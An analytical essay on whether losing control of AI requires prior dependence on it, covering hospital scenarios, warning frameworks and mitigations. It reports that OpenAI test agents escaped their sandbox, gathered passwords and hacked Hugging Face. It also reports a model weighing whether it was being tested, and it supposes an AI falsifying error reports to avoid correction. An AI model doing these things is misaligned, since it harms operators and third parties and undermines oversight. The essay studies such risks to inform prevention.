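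In *More Was Possible*, Collier argues that the book's case requires AI to jump suddenly from below human ability to far above it, and that the book barely defends this assumption. Most researchers who worry about AI takeover expect slower progress, with several competing systems and many chances to catch one misbehaving. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments do not depend on a sudden jump. Collier disagrees, because people could learn from their failures with weaker systems if there were no sudden jump.

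The speed of progress also affects whether people come to depend on AI before any system could overpower them. If AI went from mediocre to superhuman in six months, a hospital would not have time to reorganise its wards around it, let alone lose its radiologists. If the same progress took 15 years, the hospital would probably adopt each new version along the way. Even then, a system might overpower people by means that had nothing to do with their dependence.

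Sable would also need working power stations after its pandemic. Cotra and Lee, in their Asterisk debate, disagree by decades about when AI could run power stations without people. An AI that still needed human workers could control them without killing them, so its need for workers may limit how a takeover could end more than whether one could begin.

### Russell's two transitions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a different reason for not waiting until society depends on AI. In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports a 2026 podcast interview in which Russell described two dangerous transitions. At the loss-of-control transition, AI becomes capable enough to achieve its objectives regardless of what people want, and "we no longer have a say in what happens". An earlier transition, which is harder to notice, occurs when the time left before AI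 reaches that level becomes shorter than the time people need to work out how to control it.

Suppose AI will reach the dangerous level in six years and the control problem will take ten years to solve. In that case, the earlier transition has already happened, even though every existing system is still safe and people could give up AI tomorrow without much trouble. If governments delayed the dangerous system by five years while safety research continued, people would have 11 years to solve a ten-year problem. Unlike the later transition, the earlier one can be reversed by slowing down or by solving the problem faster.

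Russell says that most people he talks to believe the earlier point has passed. Gardels goes further and writes that Russell himself thinks AI has already crossed the threshold researchers long feared. Russell's remark describes informal conversations, and nobody can measure how long an unsolved problem will take to solve, so the remark is better evidence of what some experts fear than of where the transition lies.

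Neither transition depends on how many people use AI or how much they need it. Russell blames competition between developers instead. He says if a chief executive held back a new system until it was controllable, the company would go out of business and its investors would fire the chief executive. According to him, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does.

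A pause in developing new models would let people keep using the old ones, so dependence need not be the reason that stopping is so hard. A hospital could go on reading scans with this year's system while developers worked on controlling next year's. A pause would be expensive for companies that had promised investors rapid progress, even if their customers did not depend on AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

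In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breakout mainly to a research model built only for internal use. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could break into software, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most they could do.

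| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message asking other agents for help |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents are communicating and reaching the internet again |
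| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop test runs and connect its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most agents already had the required answer but concluded from published material that they also had to show they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found it, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

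The episode resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's account in one important respect. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords, information and access that might be useful to the group. This is power-seeking in a limited sense, and a difficult test was enough to produce it. But OpenAI found no plan to take over anything, and some agents refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical. The agents in the group also coordinated badly and got in the way of one another's work.

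Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems before it knew where the attack had come from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled stolen credentials. The attackers had reached a limited set of internal data, but the company found no evidence that they had altered the models it offers the public. In a 28 July update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it.

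### Whether reliance played any part

Nobody outside OpenAI used the research model, so public dependence on it cannot have caused the break-in. The agents needed a computer, a goal and enough skill to get past the barriers around them, but not customers' trust or an important job. The break-in is the best real-world evidence so far that an AI system can gain unauthorised access to the outside world before society relies on it.

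OpenAI's other choices mattered more than anyone's reliance. It had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and it later found that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In a test it designed afterwards, running a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both findings support Kraus's point that obstacles can work, but they come from the company that had failed to put the obstacles in place, and a more capable model might get past such obstacles.

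Dependence may have affected OpenAI's response. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part, though less than the research model. OpenAI deactivated the research model but kept its products available throughout. It had a safety reason to treat them differently, since the products ran with safeguards that the test lacked. But withdrawing Sol would also have disrupted customers, while withdrawing the research model affected only researchers. Neither company's statement suggests that OpenAI had to weigh safety against its customers' needs, so the incident does not show what would happen if the two conflicted.

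Hugging Face relied on AI to understand the attack. Its AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. People could presumably have done the analysis more slowly, but a faster attack might not have left them enough time. In that case, society would depend on AI for protection from AI, even if it used AI for little else.

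### A contained incident is not loss of control

Under the definition in the safety reports, the break-in was not a loss of control, since the two companies regained control without extreme cost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), published five months earlier, uses a similar test. Its five-level severity scale separates Level 3 from Level 4 mainly by whether people can still reverse what has happened. Level 4 may also involve real harm and a system that works against its own safety mechanisms. The July break-in had both, but people could still reverse it.

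OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. That description is reasonable, because the agents acted for days without the company knowing. Someone who believes that dependence must come before loss of control can still point out that people stopped the agents as soon as they noticed them and decided to act.

People can lose control of a misbehaving AI system because they are unable to stop it or because they cannot tolerate the consequences of stopping it. A simple calculation shows when each matters. Let *a* be the chance that the system can defeat every attempt to stop it. Let *d* be the chance that people cannot tolerate the consequences of stopping it, given that stopping it is possible. The chance of losing control once the system misbehaves is then *a* + (1 − *a*) × *d*. The figures below are invented.

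| Chance that the system can defeat every attempt (*a*) | Loss of control if stopping is always affordable (*d* = 0) | Loss of control if stopping is often unaffordable (*d* = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 30.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% |

Dependence accounts for nearly all the danger from a weak system, but adds only three percentage points to the risk from a system that can almost always defeat its operators. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument concerns the last row, while the July incident looks more like the first. Someone could therefore accept their argument about superintelligence and still think that dependence is the greater problem with current systems.

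The two chances may also affect each other. An AI that runs the hospital's security could use that job to resist removal, so dependence can increase *a* as well as *d*. An AI's escape might frighten people into keeping better fallbacks, which would reduce *d*.

### Models that staff consider too unsafe to release

The public cannot depend on a model that nobody has released, so unreleased models are a useful test of whether loss of control requires prior dependence. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem,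 and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Mills's sources were anonymous and the companies have not published the tests, so outsiders cannot tell what "impossible to control" meant. A model might break the rules of a test and still stop when someone turned off its computers. A model could also be unsafe to release because criminals would misuse it, which would not be a loss of control. Mills's report is good evidence that well-placed people are alarmed, but weaker evidence that any model could permanently escape human control.

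Mills also notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable can solve that problem when it finishes training, and it soon begins its takeover. Claude reached the same milestone without a takeover, which is a reason not to treat mathematical brilliance as a sign that a system can seize power. But it does not test their claim about a system that exceeds people at nearly everything.

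Developers may depend on these models too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model for coding, generating data and agentic work, and had no plans to offer it to the public. Nothing connects this model to the ones that alarmed Mills's sources, but the example shows that a company can rely on a system its customers have never seen. OpenAI's agents already run for more hours than its research staff work.

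Dependence on an AI system might matter even if it is limited to a few thousand employees. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs of deception because the company would lose too much by stopping. Dependence inside one company could therefore contribute to a disaster even if society as a whole could manage well without the model.

Some insiders told Mills that the companies should keep their strongest models in-house and sell access only through particular products, for example in science. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Such a restriction would not reduce the company's own reliance on its models. The public could also become dependent indirectly, if hospitals came to need treatments or software that only the internal model could produce.

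### Whether early misbehaviour makes people rely on AI less

Early AI misbehaviour could prevent the deep dependence that other researchers fear if it led people to use AI more cautiously. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this would happen, and write that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus finds this too sweeping, since job losses, scams and other visible harms could build support for regulation long before superintelligence. One chief executive told Russell that governments would not act until a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl occurred, and that this was the best case, because the alternative was a later and perhaps irreversible catastrophe.

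Before July 2026, competition generally pushed towards faster adoption. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that the danger "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". In March, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) reported that the US Defense Department had cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused some of its demands on safety grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, by June both companies were warning that AI was advancing faster than regulation, while they released their most powerful models and gave developers free tools.

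Afterwards, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had escaped from tests and reached real computer systems, and both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards (Fortune, 2026). In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, and introduced stricter safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company and was now arguing that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to both the incident and Astra's own abilities, so the incident only partly explains them.

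The delay was short. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely, with its strongest hacking abilities initially limited to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated its models in response to complaints about their cost and how readily they refused requests. Both companies were preparing to go public, and needed to convince governments that their products were safe and investors that sales would grow.

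Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives the break-in as an example. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order large developers to shut down their most powerful models, and the developers would have to keep the means to do so. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything, so the incident helped promote the bill but did not inspire it. The bill's reporting duty covers only events outside structured testing, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began inside a test, might not have to be reported.

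These measures try to make AI safer to rely on, but none asks hospitals or other customers to rely on it less. The victims and developers have both concluded that they need AI for protection. Hugging Face advises other companies to keep a capable AI model ready for their own defence, and OpenAI plans to use more AI to watch its agents and eventually to shut them down automatically. The incident may have made AI companies more careful while increasing the number of jobs that only AI can do fast enough.

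The warning may have deterred some people from using AI even if the total number of users kept growing. If a product gained 20 million users after July but would have gained 30 million without the incident, the incident put off 10 million people. Most customers also had little reason to leave, because the incident was mainly caused by a model they had never used and their own service kept working. An error in the hospital's drug doses would be a much better test of whether misbehaviour changes what users do.

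User numbers also measure use, and dependence can move in the opposite direction. A worried hospital might keep its AI but start training radiologists again. This would reduce its dependence without changing the number of users. A frightening incident might drive away millions of people who used AI to plan holidays, while every hospital that could no longer run its wards without AI kept using it.

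## What each causal order implies for prevention and warning signs

A hospital worried about its AI could train more radiologists, restrict what the system may do, or demand more tests before installing the next version. The best first step depends on how people are most likely to lose control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking one essential step in a pathway to losing control reduces the risk from that pathway but may leave others open.

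| Causal order | First priority | Main cost | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence suffices alone | Keep people in everyday decisions and keep delegation reversible | Wages and slower work | A capable system escaping from a laboratory |
| Dependence comes first and a failure follows | Limit deployment, access and permissions, and keep fallbacks | Less useful AI and spare staff | Slow loss of influence to AI that works as intended |
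| Misalignment waits for dependence | Keep fallbacks even after years of good behaviour | Upkeep that looks wasteful | A takeover by a system that has no need to wait |
| Misbehaviour creates dependence | Insist on records that people and rival products can read | Engineering work and some lost speed | Dependence that people choose for themselves |
| Misbehaviour needs no dependence | Test and contain systems before release | Delayed products and expensive tests | Passive loss of control after a safe release |

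### Keeping delegation reversible

If dependence alone is enough to cause a loss of control, better-behaved AI will not prevent it. People must be able to take work back from AI, and institutions must continue to need them. A hospital that keeps a few radiologists for emergencies can take the work back, but it could ignore a strike by them because it doesn't need them day to day. To keep their influence, the radiologists would need a substantial share of the daily work or a binding say in how the hospital uses AI. Either would sacrifice more than keeping them only for emergencies, because the hospital would work somewhat more slowly every day.

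*The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives a reason to start prevention before skills disappear. In its mathematical model, recovering from dependence takes 28 units of time if people retain a relearning capacity of 0.25, but 77.8 if they retain only 0.01. The paper recommends training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep this capacity above about 0.10. The units are abstract, so the model can't be used to calculate how many apprentices a hospital should hire. It also assumes that unused skills decay, and the colonoscopy studies gave only mixed evidence for this.

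Rules on human oversight often require a person to be present but don't require that person to stay competent. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes three additions for high-risk systems. Designers would document how a person could take back control, users would track their operators' abilities over time, and accident investigators would ask whether the person in charge could realistically have intervened. These checks cost less than a spare workforce, but they only reveal a loss of skill, and someone would still have to pay for training.

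### Limiting access and permissions

If dependence or access is the precondition for disaster, as in the Playbook's causal model, people can reduce the danger without knowing which failure will occur. Stix and colleagues would start with the deployment context. They consider a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and spread before people had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

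In other contexts, they would remove every affordance the task doesn't require and keep permissions to the minimum. They would repeat the review at set intervals and take into account that a very capable system might talk its users into granting more access. At the hospital, a system that recommends drug doses needs to read patients' records, but it doesn't need to send email, alter the records or start an infusion pump. A nurse would then have to act on each recommendation before it took effect, which protects patients only if the nurse can recognise a bad one. The hospital would also depend on the recommendations as much as before, so it would still need a fallback.

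An army or intelligence agency might have hundreds of permissions to review. In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) suggest using existing tests of AI on particular missions to decide which affordances and permissions to address first. This saves work but would probably miss dangers in tasks the tests don't cover.

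Stix and colleagues concede that the limits they propose make AI less useful and may not last. In case society becomes vulnerable anyway, they recommend emergency plans, tests designed for each context, controls on what a system can affect, and monitoring by both people and AI. The monitoring could itself create dependence on AI if only another AI can read the logs fast enough.

### Testing before anyone relies on a system

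If AI systems can misbehave before people depend on them, developers have to test and contain them before customers use them. A customer such as a hospital can do little about a model that escapes from its developer. Given Apollo Research's concern about inherited misalignment, developers also have to test and contain models that they use only internally.

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before using the model more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during later use (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be under test. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that testing before release is necessary but cannot be the main form of control. They also want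 developers to release models in stages, monitor them in use, handle incidents and regularly renew their authorisation.

Releasing a model in stages helps only if the developer can still withdraw it after each stage. If the first 20 hospitals to use a model dismiss their radiologists during the trial, a bad result will come too late for them to go back. A trial should therefore require participants to keep their old arrangements until it ends, which means paying for both systems.

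### Circuit-breakers and escalating measures

Gruetzemacher considers what to do once people have lost control and regaining it would be extremely costly. For accidental loss of control, which includes overdependence, he recommends circuit-breakers. These are automatic measures that people prepare in advance and can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. For adversarial loss of control, he recommends escalating measures. Officials authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because an intelligent adversary will adapt.

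| Severity | Circuit-breakers for accidental incidents | Escalating measures for adversarial incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated software, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against them |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks | Shutting down networks, denying computing power |
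| Class 2 | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting cross-border links | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm |

Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. Escalating measures would need authorisation at the national security level, and the most severe could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

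Circuit-breakers suit AI systems that interact too fast for people to follow, but they are a poor remedy for overdependence. Gruetzemacher calls overdependence "slow capture" and expects it to take years, so there may be no sudden change to trigger a circuit-breaker. Dependence also means that disconnecting the AI would itself cause harm. A stock exchange can reopen soon after a halt because its traders still know how to trade. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect human abilities to return once they remove an AI system, but that they may lack skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in their own judgement.

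His proposals for resilience are better suited to overdependence. He wants governments to secure food, medicine and electricity so that societies can survive a shutdown, which would also make leaders more willing to order one. He thinks this second benefit applies only to adversarial incidents, because circuit-breakers trigger without anyone's permission. But people choose whether to install a breaker and how easily it trips. A health minister who knows that tripping the breaker will close hospitals has good reason to make it less sensitive.

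### A misaligned system that people cannot do without

Suppose all of a country's hospitals use one AI system to set drug doses, and engineers discover that it has been falsifying error reports to avoid correction. The incident is adversarial because the system is undermining oversight, but the hospitals are also overdependent on it. Gruetzemacher accepts that his categories can overlap, and for both he considers how deeply AI has become part of infrastructure. He does not explain how responders would tell the categories apart during an incident.

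An automatic circuit-breaker would stop the bad doses at once but leave the hospitals without any doses. Gruetzemacher wants a compromised breaker to disconnect the AI by default, which could be dangerous here. The system might also trigger a few false alarms so that the ministry turns the breaker off. Escalating step by step would give pharmacists time to take over, but also give the system time to hide copies of itself or do more damage.

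Suppose, using invented numbers, that an immediate cut-off would harm 600 patients. A ten-day handover would harm 100 through staff mistakes, plus however many the AI harms during those ten days. If the AI harms 20 patients a day, the handover harms 300 in total and is the better choice. If the AI notices the plan and harms 60 a day, the total is 700 and the ministry should have cut it off immediately. At 50 a day, both options harm the same number of patients.

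The ministry would therefore have to guess how the system would react. If the hospitals had practised working without it, an immediate cut-off might harm only 50 patients. That is fewer than the handover mistakes alone would harm, so the ministry could act without first working out what kind of incident it faced.

### Warning signs that concern only the AI's behaviour

Early warning would give the ministry more time. The Institute for Security and Technology adapted its framework from a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has happened. The framework has seven indicators:

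- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing aligned;
- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users or persuading operators to relax controls;
- deception, or systematically giving people false beliefs;
- self-preservation, or avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as passwords or computer access;
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training;
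- drift, or a gradual loss of alignment while the system is in use.

Six warning levels then describe how common and serious the indications are.

| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two indicators in the same system |
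| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

The institute takes no position on the current level. It distinguishes losing control *to* AI, when society gradually gives up decisions, from losing control *of* AI, when a system gets around its limits. But all seven indicators describe what an AI system does, not how much people depend on it.

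The hospital's well-behaved AI would be at Level 0 both before and after the last radiologist retired, even though the director can no longer switch it off. The framework could detect a gradual increase in deception, but it would miss a gradual loss of control to a well-behaved system. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says that the greatest danger is a loss of control too gradual for people to notice in time. Verma and Tkeshelashvili illustrate dependence by comparing AI to the engine of an aeroplane full of passengers, but their table of warning signs for Mythos Preview also lists only the model's behaviour, such as searching for passwords.

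This omission also makes misbehaviour harder to rate, because Levels 3 and 4 differ largely in how reversible the problem is. Suppose the AI systems of two hospitals show the same two indicators, but one hospital has pharmacists who can take over by evening and the other has none. Only the first hospital can easily reverse the problem. The institute warns that organisations may already be using such systems widely by Level 4, when it would be too late to start training pharmacists. A second scale for dependence, reported alongside the first, would show where the same behaviour was more dangerous.

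### A dependence audit for one hospital

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, offers a basis for such a scale. British financial regulators already require firms to decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate and to show that they can stay within that limit. Shelby proposes that firms list every AI component under the service it supports and ask how the service would continue without that component. A component is substitutable if another model could replace it, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced or manual form, and irreducible if no workable fallback exists. Critical services with irreducible components need the most attention.

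Suppose a neighbouring hospital, which depends less on AI than the first, does an audit in December 2026. One supplier's model performs all four functions in the table.

| Function that stops without AI | Longest safe interruption | Time to restore by hand | Staff able to do it | Staff needed | Last drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading emergency scans | 1 hour | 30 hours | 2 | 9 | Never |
| Checking drug doses | 2 hours | 1 hour | 14 | 13 | March 2026 |
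| Assigning beds | 6 hours | 4 hours, on paper | 6 | 5 | June 2023 |
| Writing discharge letters | 72 hours | 2 hours | 40 | 3 | October 2026 |

Emergency scans are the obvious problem. The hospital needs two readers at all times, which is 336 hours of work a week and requires nine people working 40 hours each. Its two remaining readers could cover 80 hours. Even if the hospital brought in outside radiologists after 30 hours, they would be too late, because patients can safely wait only one hour.

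Bed allocation looks safe until the hospital runs a drill of its paper fallback. The drill takes nine hours because the forms refer to wards that closed two years ago. Shelby calls a fallback fictional if it exists in documents but nobody has kept it staffed and practiced. This one is easy to repair, since the hospital only has to rewrite the forms and repeat the drill.

The table also does not show a problem that arises only if the supplier's model fails everywhere at once. Four of the six people who can assign beds are also among the 14 who can check doses. The hospital then has 16 people for work that needs 18, although each function appears to have enough when counted separately. Similarly, Shelby recommends assessing each supplier as a whole, because a firm that examines each use separately can overlook its total reliance on one company.

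Simple scores can hide these details. *When Not to Automate* (2026) gives each role a recovery score, half based on whether a manual backup exists and half on how long the role can be interrupted. A role that can tolerate one hour of downtime scores 0.84 without a backup and 0.64 with one. The hospital could get the lower, better score with a folder of instructions that nobody has opened for years. The number of competent staff and the date of the last drill are harder to fake.

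An AI system can also keep running while its accuracy declines. Shelby calls this silent degradation and recommends deciding in advance how inaccurate a system may become before the service counts as failed. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests inserting errors to see whether staff notice them, and temporarily removing the AI to see whether work continues safely. If output with AI rises while unaided performance falls, staff are becoming less able to take over when the AI fails, even though the productivity figures look excellent.

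### The benefits that limits give up

Limits on delegation can harm people too. In the Swedish screening trial, AI helped radiologists detect about seven more of every 100 breast cancers. If a hospital had its radiologists read a tenth of the scans without AI to keep in practice, and the same difference applied, screening would miss about seven more cancers among every 1,000 women with the disease. This policy would certainly harm those women, but the failure it is meant to protect others from might never happen.

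The hospital can avoid most of this harm, and patients would still benefit from the AI, if radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* recommends a similar exercise for students, who make a first judgement, look at the AI's answer and explain what changed their minds. If recording a first reading added five minutes to each of 6,000 scans a year, it would take 500 hours, or roughly a quarter of one full-time post.

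Some limits have no such easy alternative. If AI can switch power lines faster than any operator, forbidding this may cause more blackouts. It therefore makes sense to protect only the human abilities whose loss would be dangerous. The audited hospital, for example, has a strong reason to find seven more people who can read emergency scans, but little reason to make doctors write discharge letters without AI.

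Ten hospitals could save money by sharing one team of nine emergency radiologists. At £150,000 each, the team would cost £1.35 million a year, or £135,000 per hospital. The team would be large enough to cover one hospital if its AI failed. But if all ten used the same model and it failed everywhere, nine people would have to do the work of 90.
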